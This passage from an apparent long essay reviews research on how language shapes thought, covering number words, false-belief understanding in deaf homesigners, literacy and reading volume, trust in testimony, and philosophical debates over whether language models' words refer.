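Da Silva Sinha and colleagues warn that outsiders may know little about a language. An earlier description credited Awetý, spoken by about 365 people in Brazil, with only five or ten number terms, but the researchers found twenty. Twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on non-verbal tasks with numbers up to 20. This fits the idea that people can handle exact numbers as high as they have words for, but the researchers did not test numbers above 20, for which Awetý has no words. Some participants also spoke other languages, including one with its own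 words up to 20.

Other findings suggest that people can sometimes judge exact quantities without number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, apparently by remembering how the objects were arranged. A Columbia University project page listing work by Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas reports that some deaf Nicaraguans who could not recite a counting list judged large sets exactly in certain situations.

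Number words are therefore probably not the only way to represent seven exactly. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers in the Tsimane' study, told MIT News that fingers would also work, as long as people have some separate way to represent the number. The homesigners had fingers and a reason to count, but still did not develop a counting system. So a person seems likely to invent far less than she could in principle.

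### Understanding that someone is wrong

Language may also help people learn what others think. In a standard test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must understand that Sally falsely believes the marble is still in the basket. Most hearing children pass such tests by about age five.

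Deaf children make a useful comparison because their access to language varies widely. Only 5–10% of them have deaf parents who sign (Gagne and Coppola, 2017, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*). Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) studied 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children on false-belief tests, while those with hearing parents were behind, even on tests that used very little language. Deafness itself therefore does not seem to cause the delay.

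Nicaraguan Sign Language gives further evidence. Deaf children began to create it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a school in Managua brought many of them together for the first time, and later pupils developed it further. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that adults who had learned only the early form as children did worse on false-belief tasks. The study it cites, by Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), also followed the older signers for about two years. They learned more signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, and their understanding of false beliefs improved. Because they were already adults, the change is hard to explain as part of growing up.

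Gagne and Coppola studied people with still less language, comparing four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35 with six of the first signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing Spanish speakers with very little schooling. All three groups did equally well on tests of what another person can see. In the simplest test, the experimenter held up a picture with a cat on one side and a cap on the other, and participants had to say which one she could see. The homesigners also did as well as the others on the "false photograph" task, in which people must remember what a photograph shows after the scene has changed.

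But the homesigners did worse on the false belief task, even though the researchers kept its language to a minimum. The false photograph task makes it less likely that they just had trouble keeping outdated information in mind. Lack of schooling can't easily explain the result either, because the hearing group averaged less than half a year of school and still did better. Gagne and Coppola are more cautious, and say that language, education, or both must help. Some people in the comparison groups also failed, so ordinary access to language does not guarantee success on this kind of test.

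The homesigners had watched people make mistakes all their lives, so it's not clear what language would have added. People may learn about beliefs mainly from others saying what they think, or having a word like "think" may draw attention to something invisible. Some psychologists give more weight to grammar, since a sentence such as "she thinks that the marble is in the basket" can be true even when the marble is somewhere else. The Nicaraguan studies are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

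### Needing language to learn and needing it to think

These findings bear on a broader dispute about how language affects human thinking. Lupyan and colleagues argue that language transforms thinking because learning a vocabulary gives people thousands of ready-made abstractions. Their main example is number words, but they think the argument applies to vocabulary generally. They also cite experiments in which people learned new categories more easily when the categories had names.

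Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) disagree in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They accept that language has changed human culture by passing on knowledge, but argue that people do not think with it. Piantadosi and Gibson also worked on the Tsimane' study, whose abstract concluded that language enables concepts of large exact numbers.

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that thought does not require language. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some of these people can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Other evidence comes from brain scans of healthy people. Researchers first find the areas that respond when a volunteer reads or hears language, then scan the same person during other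 tasks. The language areas are largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's minds. Some people with Williams syndrome or schizophrenia have trouble reasoning although their language is close to normal, so language is not sufficient for thought either.

Studies of people with aphasia are strong evidence that adults can do many kinds of thinking without using language at the time. They are much weaker evidence about how adults learned to think in those ways, because the participants had used language for decades before losing it. Lupyan and colleagues make this point about false beliefs. People with aphasia have little trouble understanding them, but homesigners (deaf people who grew up without access to a conventional language) do, as we would expect if people need language to acquire the concept but not to use it.

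Fedorenko and colleagues reply that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. But the evidence they cite starts at about age four, when children already know a great many words, and they list what these areas do before then as an open question. They also reply that people who grew up without language can still reason in complex ways, learn mathematics and acquire rich knowledge of the world, though with some delays. This seems right, and it rules out the view that all complex thought depends on language. It doesn't show that such people acquire every concept that speakers do, and the homesigners' trouble with the number seven suggests that they don't.

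Lupyan and colleagues also believe that language continues to help adults think. They cite studies in which people with aphasia did badly on non-verbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Fedorenko and colleagues can answer that a stroke often also damages neighbouring brain areas, so even a large number of people who have lost both abilities may just have larger injuries. That is a good answer, because one person who reasons normally without language is enough to show that language is not necessary for reasoning.

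Experiments with healthy people avoid this problem. Russian has two ordinary words for blue, and Xie and Alanwar report that Russian speakers are quicker to tell the two kinds of blue apart, except when they are also doing a verbal task. So language can affect a judgement while people are making it. But everyone with normal colour vision can see both blues, and the words affect only how quickly people tell them apart. A verbal task could also interfere by taking up memory or attention, although that would not easily explain why it removes an advantage specific to one pair of colours.

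It is harder to say whether number concepts depend on language. People with aphasia can still calculate, and the brain's language areas don't respond to arithmetic, so adults do not seem to need words such as "nine" to use the concept. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the numeral "9" is also a symbol and need not involve language. However, the Tsimane' who ran out of number words could not match quantities exactly, which suggests that they needed some symbol during the task and had no others. People may therefore need symbols both to learn exact numbers and to use them, and need words mainly because most people first acquire the symbols through words.

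People do not always learn the same abstraction from the same word. Xie and Alanwar describe research that found between five and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who assumed that others meant the same as they did. Such differences are less likely with a counting list, because anyone who puts "eight" before "seven" soon gets corrected. Number may therefore be an unusually favourable example for Lupyan and colleagues.

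In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull defends a third position, that language has no purpose but does create thoughts, which people mostly communicate to themselves. He argues from aesthetics and a theory of grammar, so his case does little to explain how people with severe aphasia can still reason.

### Speech without writing

To learn what text in particular contributes, researchers need to study people who have a full language but can't read. Homesigners lack both speech and writing, so studying them can't separate the effects of the two.

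The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers, many of them illiterate, in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 1931 and 1932, when the government was introducing schools and collective farms. He showed them pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which one did not belong. People with a year or two of schooling picked the log, because the others are tools. Most of the illiterate villagers said that all four belonged together, since the tools are no use without wood. They often still said the log was needed after Luria suggested that the other three were alike.

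Luria also gave them logical puzzles. In one, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Illiterate villagers tended to say they didn't know because they had never been there, and one added that the only bear he had seen was black. The chairman of a collective farm, who could barely read, replied that going by Luria's words, they should all be white.

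Luria concluded that literacy and modern work had changed how people reasoned. But the people who could read had also gone to school or taken courses, and many had new jobs in which they had to plan and discuss things with strangers. They had probably also learned that when a teacher asks a question like this, they should accept the premises without asking how he knows them. Someone who answers "going by your words" draws the inference without vouching for the result, so the villagers' answers may show more about what they thought it reasonable to claim than about whether they could reason from the premises.

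In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to study reading separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who have had their own script since the nineteenth century. People usually learned the script at home from a friend or relative and used it for letters and records. Some people learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, others learned English at school, and many could not read at all. This let Scribner and Cole compare people who could read but had never been to school with people who could read and had been to school, and with people who had neither learned to read nor been to school.

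*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that people who could read only Vai did little better than illiterate people on tasks like Luria's. Schooling had a larger effect, especially on how well people explained their answers to logical puzzles. Reading Vai did help with some tasks that resembled how people used the script. For example, Vai readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, perhaps because writing letters had taught them to consider what an absent reader doesn't know. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at remembering lists in order, which resembled how they had memorised the text.

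These results count against the strongest claims about writing. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued that writing changes how people think because it lets them put statements side by side, notice contradictions, and arrange words in lists and tables. Walter Ong, a literary scholar who drew on Luria's interviews, claimed in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing restructures consciousness. If learning to read were enough to cause these changes, the Vai readers should have shown them.

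Goody could reply that the Vai used their script for a narrow range of purposes and had no libraries or large body of scholarship in it. He was mainly interested in how written records change a society over centuries, which an experiment with individual readers can't test. His more modest claim, that it is easier to compare two statements when both are on paper, seems hard to deny. But then the effect comes from what people do with writing, and a person who can't read could still benefit, for instance by learning from someone who can. Xie and Alanwar report that reading also reorganises parts of the visual cortex, however people use it. This changes how people process what they see, but it isn't evidence about whether they reason more abstractly.

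People can also pass on a great deal without writing. Indian priests preserved the Vedas, a large collection of hymns and ritual texts, by training pupils to recite them in several patterns. Some of these patterns repeat the words in a different order so that mistakes are easier to notice. Goody doubted that anyone could have kept such long texts fixed without writing, but most scholars of the Vedas think priests did so for centuries. In Micronesia, navigators learned from their elders which stars dozens of islands lie under, and used this knowledge to sail long distances out of sight of land.

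Oral knowledge is lost if one generation of pupils doesn't learn it, whereas a book can sit unread for centuries and still be useful. People without special training also tend to change a story when they pass it on. Albert Lord, who recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia from the 1930s, found that they claimed to repeat a song word for word although their performances differed considerably. Most people without writing can have concepts of distant places, ancestors and gods that they know only from words, but they have fewer ways to check whether those words have changed.

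### How much language people hear and read

In societies with books, how much a person gets from text depends on how much she reads. Children hear a lot of language before they can read. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month and estimated in 1995 that children hear between 13 and 45 million words by the age of four, depending on their parents' social class. These figures are rough because the sample was small and the researchers counted mainly speech addressed to the child.

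Differences in reading are much larger. In a study published in 1988 by Richard Anderson, Paul Wilson and Linda Fielding, 155 American fifth graders, aged about 10 or 11, kept diaries of what they did outside school. The median child read books for less than five minutes a day, or about 282,000 words a year. The yearly total was about 8,000 words at the 10th percentile, 1.8 million at the 90th and 4.4 million at the 98th.

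Xie and Alanwar give an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, an adult who reads for half an hour a day covers about 2.6 million words a year, and one who reads for two hours a day covers more than 10 million. Reading conveys information about as fast as listening does, since they put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at about 39.

Books differ from speech mainly in the kind of language they contain. In 1988, Donald Hayes and Margaret Ahrens counted how many words per thousand fell outside the 10,000 most common in English.

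| Source | Rarer words per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific articles | 128.0 |
| Newspapers | 68.3 |
| Books for adults | 52.7 |
| Books for children | 30.9 |
| Prime-time television for adults | 22.7 |
| Conversation between college graduates | 17.3 |
| Books for preschool children | 16.3 |

A children's book has almost twice as many rarer words as conversation between educated adults. Jessica Montag reported in 2019 that picture books also contain more passive sentences and relative clauses ("the dog that the girl chased") than parents' ordinary speech to children. Many children hear these books before they can read, so some of the language they learn by listening comes from text.

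It is harder to say how much of a person's vocabulary comes from reading. In 1987, William Nagy, Patricia Herman and Richard Anderson had 352 pupils read passages from school textbooks and tested them six days later. Pupils had about a 1 in 20 chance of learning a difficult word from reading a passage that contained it. Conceptual difficulty was the only property of the words that clearly affected the chance of learning them. A pupil seems much less likely to learn a word this way if she also has to learn a new concept.

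For a rough estimate, suppose a child reads a million words a year, including schoolwork, and does not know 2% of them. If she learns 1 in 20 of those, she gains about 1,000 words. Landauer and Dumais estimate that children learn 10 to 15 new words a day, or 3,650 to 5,475 a year, so reading would directly account for about a fifth to a quarter of them. If they are also right that reading improves a child's knowledge of words she doesn't encounter, the share could be well over half. Children who read a lot do have larger vocabularies, but this doesn't show that reading is the cause, because children with larger vocabularies also find reading easier and more enjoyable.

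According to figures collected by Xie and Alanwar, a native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words by age 20, counting "run" and "running" as one. By that age, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. The lower figure seems to underestimate the total for some people, since Hart and Risley's highest estimate for four-year-olds is already 45 million.

Language models learn from far more text than people do. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. Meta reported more than 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion in 2025 for Qwen3, the family of text-only models that Wang and colleagues told to imagine seeing things. Companies generally do not publish these figures for the leading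 commercial models of 2026.

Xie and Alanwar estimate that a large language model is trained on 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person takes in by age 20. The ratio is probably higher for Qwen3. Its 36 trillion training tokens would be about 27 trillion words if they were all English, or roughly 70,000 to 900,000 times what a person takes in by 20. Reading that many words at 238 a minute without stopping would take more than 200,000 years. But the training data covers over a hundred languages, and some of it is computer code or text that other models generated, rather than language that people wrote for each other.

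## Taking other people's word

Most sentences that people hear and read make claims, such as that the Earth is round or that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and few define words. A person who believes such a claim because someone made it is relying on testimony. The claim may just add a fact to a concept she already has, but it can also change the concept, because she has to fit it with everything else she believes.

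### Combining what they hear with what they see

Children's ideas about the Earth are the best-known example. Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer (1992), in *Mental Models of the Earth*, interviewed 60 American children aged about 6 to 11. Most said the Earth is round. The researchers then asked questions the children had probably never heard an adult answer, such as where they would end up if they walked in a straight line for many days and whether they could fall off the edge.

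Only 23 children consistently answered as if people live all over the outside of a ball. Another 12 described a hollow ball with people on flat ground inside it, and eight described two Earths, a flat one under their feet and a round one in the sky. Four thought the ball was flattened where people live, one described a disc, one described a rectangle, and 11 gave answers that didn't fit together. Three of 20 first graders gave the adult answer, compared with 12 of 20 fifth graders.

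No adult had taught these children that people live inside the Earth. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that the children had combined what adults told them with two lessons from experience, that the ground is flat and that things fall unless something holds them up. The children with two Earths kept their old idea of the Earth and added a round one somewhere else. A child who accepts that people live all over a ball has to change more, because "down" must now mean towards the centre, which is a different direction in Australia.

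The study probably overstates how many children have such strange ideas. In 2007, Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave 350 adults a drawing task that researchers had used with five-year-olds. Fewer than half drew a scientifically correct picture, and 15% drew one that researchers had taken as a sign of a child's mistaken theory. The adults said they found the task confusing, and children probably do too. But other evidence suggests that children depend on what adults tell them. Michael Siegal and colleagues reported in 2004 that Australian children knew more about the Earth's shape than English children of the same age, even though the ground looks equally flat in both countries. The researchers suggested that Australians teach it earlier.

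### Germs, God and other things children cannot observe

In *Trust in Testimony* (2006), Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig reviewed what children believe about things they can't observe. For example, four- and five-year-olds say that people need a brain to think and remember, but many don't think people need one to walk. Over the next few years, they come to see the brain as necessary for nearly everything a person does. They could hardly work this out by watching people, since everyone they see has one.

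Harris and Koenig use religious beliefs to argue that testimony does more than give children the kind of information they could have gathered themselves with better eyes or a microscope. By about five, many children know that their mother can be wrong about what is in a closed box, but say that God would not be. They have therefore learned that God is an exception to a rule about minds, which they could not have learned by observation.

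Harris and Koenig found that children think about invisible scientific and religious things in much the same way. Children are sure that germs exist without knowing what they look like. Many also believe in God, though some are less confident about God than about germs. Harris and Koenig suggest that children pick up this difference in confidence from how adults talk. A parent who tells a child to wash the germs off her hands takes for granted that germs exist. Adults are more likely to say that they "believe in" God, which implies that other people don't.

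*The Development and Diversity of Religious Cognition and Behavior*, the Developing Belief Network's plan for a study in many cultures, predicts that children will be more likely to name a particular source for what they know about religious beings than for what they know about people, especially where the children think their community disagrees. For some beings, children also have more than other people's word. *The child’s pantheon* points out that believing in Santa Claus or the Tooth Fairy involves doing certain things, and a child who leaves out a tooth and finds a coin has what looks like evidence.

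Children can also accept two accounts that seem to conflict. Harris and Marta Giménez told Spanish children aged about 7 and 11 stories in which a grandparent died. A doctor spoke about the death in one version, and a priest in the other. After hearing the priest's version, children were more likely to say that the grandparent's mind or body still worked in some way, and older children said this more often than younger ones. So the older children had not simply replaced a religious idea of death with a biological one.

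### Which informants children believe

Trust matters even when a child is only learning a word. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* gives the example of someone who points to a flower and calls it a gorgeous sobralia. The listener can conclude that "sobralia" means that kind of flower only if she thinks the speaker is honest and knows about flowers.

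In an experiment that Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Harris published in 2004, three- and four-year-olds watched two adults name familiar objects. One adult called a ball a ball, and the other called it a shoe. Each adult then gave an unfamiliar object a different made-up name. Children who could say which adult had been right before tended to accept that adult's name for the new object.

Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues (2007) varied how often each of two adults was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult even when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when one adult had made no mistakes. Vikram Jaswal and Leslie Neely reported in 2006 that preschoolers believed an adult over a child if both had been right before, but believed the child if only the child had been right.

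Children also use less sensible criteria. According to *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, preschoolers consider an informant's attractiveness and group membership as well as her expertise and whether she could see what she is talking about. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* notes that young children are more likely to defer to someone who says she "knows" something than to someone who says she "thinks" it. This is useful if people choose their words carefully, but it also rewards overconfidence.

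These experiments may make children look more critical than they are, because the two adults disagree and the child has to choose. With only one informant, young children can be very trusting. In a study by Jaswal and colleagues (2010), an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. The children kept believing her, although they learned more easily to ignore a misleading arrow. *Epistemology for Beginners* suggests that young children can understand when a statement is false, but their trust in speakers sometimes hides this ability.

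### Whether trust has to be earned

Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe what others tell us. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that we have no reason to trust testimony except our experience that reports usually match the facts. On this view, testimony is like any other evidence. We can infer an event from a report for the same reason we can infer fire from smoke, which is that we have often found the two together. Philosophers call this reductionism, because it reduces our reasons for trusting testimony to perception, memory and inference.

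Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that human beings naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He pointed out that if trust came from experience, small children would have the least and adults the most. But children begin by believing almost everything and learn to be suspicious. Jaswal's three-year-olds fit this description well. The experiments with two informants suggest that Hume was partly right too, since children soon start keeping track of who has been wrong.

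Neither finding shows whether children's trust is justified. A follower of Hume could say that three-year-olds trust people without good reason and only later acquire one. The problem with this answer is that small children would not really know things like their own birthday. Adults might not know their birthdays either, since they also learned them from other people.

C. A. J. Coady (1992), in *Testimony*, argued that adults can't justify their trust in testimony in the way Hume required. Hume says that "we" have found reports to be reliable. If he means people in general, the argument assumes that testimony is reliable in order to prove it, because each of us knows about other people's observations mainly from their reports. If he means each person separately, the claim is false, because nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of what she believes. Coady noted that many people have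 never seen a birth and that most have never examined the circulation of the blood, though they have no doubt about either.

A reductionist can reply that nobody needs to check everything. A person checks testimony whenever she finds the milk where someone said it was, and thousands of these small tests could amount to a good sample. But the sample is biased because it consists of claims that are easy to check, and someone who is reliable about where the milk is may not be reliable about germs. A person can cite the success of antibiotics as evidence that what she was told about germs is true, but unless she has taken some and recovered, she probably knows of that success only from testimony too.

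Elizabeth Fricker proposed a more modest form of reductionism in the 1990s. She agreed that nobody can show that testimony in general is reliable, but thought an adult should still have reasons to trust a particular speaker each time, such as signs that the speaker is sincere and knows the subject. This seems a better description of careful adults. But much of what an adult uses to judge a speaker, such as knowing what a medical degree is and which newspapers make things up, also came from testimony.

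Another of Coady's arguments bears more directly on concepts. Hume treats it as a discovery that reports usually match the facts, which implies that we could have discovered that they never do. Coady asked readers to imagine Martians whose reports never matched the facts. An explorer could not work out what their words meant, because she would need them to mostly say "tree" when there are trees. So a community must tell the truth fairly often for its words to mean anything. This is a good reason to reject complete doubt about testimony, but it doesn't show that people are reliable about subjects far removed from these basic uses.

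Several schools of Indian philosophy, including Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā, count testimony (*śabda*) as a source of knowledge in its own right, alongside perception and inference. The Nyāya school defines it as the teaching of a trustworthy person, who must know the subject and want to tell the truth. Other schools, including the Buddhist followers of Dignāga, treated it as a kind of inference, much as Hume did. (Whether people can take someone's word about right and wrong is a separate dispute.)

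### Borrowing what a word refers to

To believe what someone says about elms, a person needs a word that refers to elms, and she can rely on other people for that too. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms by deferring to people who could. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) offers a way to check this. If someone like Putnam points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false. If his word "beech" covered both trees, his statement would be true.

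Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and XYZ there, because each community had learned to use it around a different liquid. Putnam still required speakers to know the usual stereotype of a thing, such as that tigers are striped. He said there was not much point in talking about tigers with someone who points at a snowball and asks if it is a tiger.

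Putnam's examples are mainly about what words refer to. In his 1979 paper *Individualism and the Mental*, Tyler Burge extended the idea to what people think. He described a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists and fingers. The patient then comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

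Burge then asked readers to imagine the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. The man would say the same words there and be right. Burge concluded that this man would not be thinking about arthritis, since nobody around him has a word for it. The only difference between the two cases is how other people use a word, so the community's usage partly determines what a person thinks.

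One can object that the patient has his own concept, which covers pains in both joints and thighs, and is wrong only about what the word "arthritis" means. His reaction counts against this. If he had only chosen the wrong word, he could say that he still has the disease he had in mind, under another name. Instead, he accepts that he was wrong about his thigh. Not everyone would react this way, though, and the objection seems right about people who care more about their own idea than the common meaning.

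Names work in a similar way. According to Saul Kripke, parents give a baby a name and use it when they talk to their friends, who pass it on to others. A man far along this chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist and couldn't tell him from another, Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before, a condition that matters for the later dispute about AI. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

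Requiring speakers to intend to keep a name's reference doesn't quite work, because the reference can change even when they do. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island. He meant to follow earlier speakers, but the name now refers to the island. A chain of use explains how people can refer to things they know little about, but reference also depends on how later speakers use the name.

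### Having only the word

Perhaps a person who borrows a word in this way has the word but not the concept. François Recanati discusses a pupil who doesn't know what a synecdoche is but believes his teacher, who says that Cicero's prose is full of them. The pupil might believe only that the teacher's sentence is true, whatever it means. Evans similarly thought that someone who repeats a name without knowing whom it names could say something about that person without having a thought about him.

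The objection is most convincing when the speaker knows almost nothing. Putnam knew that elms are deciduous trees, and Burge's patient knew a great deal about arthritis, so both could ask sensible questions and recognise a correction. Recanati's pupil can do much less, but he could still acquire the concept by looking up "synecdoche" and finding out what his teacher meant. Whether he already has it may be a matter of taste.

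People also find it hard to tell how much of a concept they have and how much they are leaving to others. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a related problem in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zip or a can opener works. Then they wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their scores were lower.

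Participants overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests they were not just overconfident in general. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. But Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated themselves most on devices with visible parts, so looking at things can also make people think they understand them. Another explanation, in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Neither of these last two explanations has much to do with trusting experts.

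In 2014, Jonathan Kominsky and Keil tested a case closer to Putnam's elms. They asked people how many differences they could list between the meanings of two similar words, and then had them list the differences. Both adults and children overestimated how many they knew, young children most of all. The researchers concluded that people don't realise how much they rely on others to fix exactly what their words refer to. Someone who uses "elm" and "beech" confidently may therefore not notice that she is deferring to others.

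### Whether a language model's words refer

Neither a language model nor anyone alive today has encountered Napoleon. If people can still refer to him through a chain of other people's words, a language model might be able to do the same.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can use a name to refer to someone they know nothing true about. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. But when Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the trail would not refer to anyone. Luke knows nothing true about Peano that would explain the difference, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name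 goes back to Peano.

Now suppose a language model trained on the same text produces the sentence. A common objection is that the model receives only strings of symbols, which do not by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have already used these strings to refer to things, and that this history can give a word its reference even if the user doesn't know the history. They think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words, and they do not claim to have settled it.

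They also imagine Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen connected to his brain. If he learned to write about Peano, most people would probably agree that he was referring to Peano. That seems right, but Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably means it. We may count him as one of us because he wants things, and it is unclear whether a language model does.

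### The missing intention

Kripke's condition about intentions is the main difficulty. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, because small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or their community. They leave open whether a language model could have even that slight an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what a word means depends on what speakers intend. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that Sita is wrong. If so, her word meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi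 and Schoubye argue that a word's ordinary meaning also depends on speakers' intentions, since nothing about a sound or a string of letters determines which language it belongs to.

They allow that such intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she has the relevant intention if the animal concept leads her to speak. They deny that language models have anything similar, partly because a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it means. A model does start with the same numbers for "bat" each time, but it then computes new ones from the whole passage, so this part of their argument seems wrong. They could still say that the new numbers have no fixed interpretation. They also describe everything the model does as predicting tokens, with no step at which it intends to say anything. The blogger anotherpanacea objects in *Denotation Without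 Answerability* that no neuron intends anything either, although people do.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states and tries to show that the names they use refer anyway. In his view, a person needs the right intention only when she first learns a name. After that, she just has to avoid intending something different. His later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, explains that Kripke required the intention in order to exclude people who stop following the existing practice, such as someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. People are free to do this, but developers build language models to continue the practice in their training text, so the design serves the same purpose as a person's intention.

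In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green rejects Koch's claim that models learn and use words in "just the same way" as people, and calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Green thinks a system's words can refer to things as long as it produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. He points out that he could utter a Swahili sentence about a dog barking without understanding it, and the word for dog would still refer to dogs. Koch replies that producing a word also requires an intention, since a person who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" has not said the word "go".

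Koch's answer to the first objection is convincing, because he claims only that models continue the same practice, not that they work like people. But models probably don't always continue it. If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what to feed him, the chatbot will probably answer about the aardvark. Its design lets it follow either use of the name, so something else must determine which one it follows on a given occasion. The user's intention could determine this here, but not in cases where no user has one.

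In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a system can refer to something without having intentions, if that thing is the main source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the model learned about the name, then on this view a message to another Muhammad about his credit score would refer to the boxer.

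### Libraries and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that a language model's words can refer to things even if the model has no intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to copy it. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference because it depends on what the original author wrote.

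Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald respond with the example of a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program copied the name from one place and the structure from another. A program that picked words at random could produce the same sentence by accident, but they think it would then be a list of meaningful words rather than a meaningful sentence. Language models are more like the first program because they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

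Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a language with the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on it would end up the same as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to the statistics of the text rather than its meaning. But a photocopier would also work the same way on a page in either language, and they accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original. An externalist would expect the two models to be the same, because the same internal workings can go with different meanings if the history is different, as with "water" on Twin Earth.

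Newly coined names are a harder problem for the comparison with libraries. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed after the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it is unlikely that anyone had called him that before, so the model probably did not copy the reference from its training text. They also suggested asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, because nothing in the training text could refer to a picture that did not exist yet. They assumed that models could do this and did not test it systematically.

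They consider whether human intentions could supply the reference some other way:

| Whose intentions? | Lederman and Mahowald's doubt |
|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers in training | Models that never had such training also seem to produce meaningful text |
| The developers | One team could build the model as a chatbot and another build the same model only to measure how likely sentences are |
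| The user | A random process could happen to generate the same request |
| The reader | Readers can also find meaning in patterns that the wind makes in the sand |

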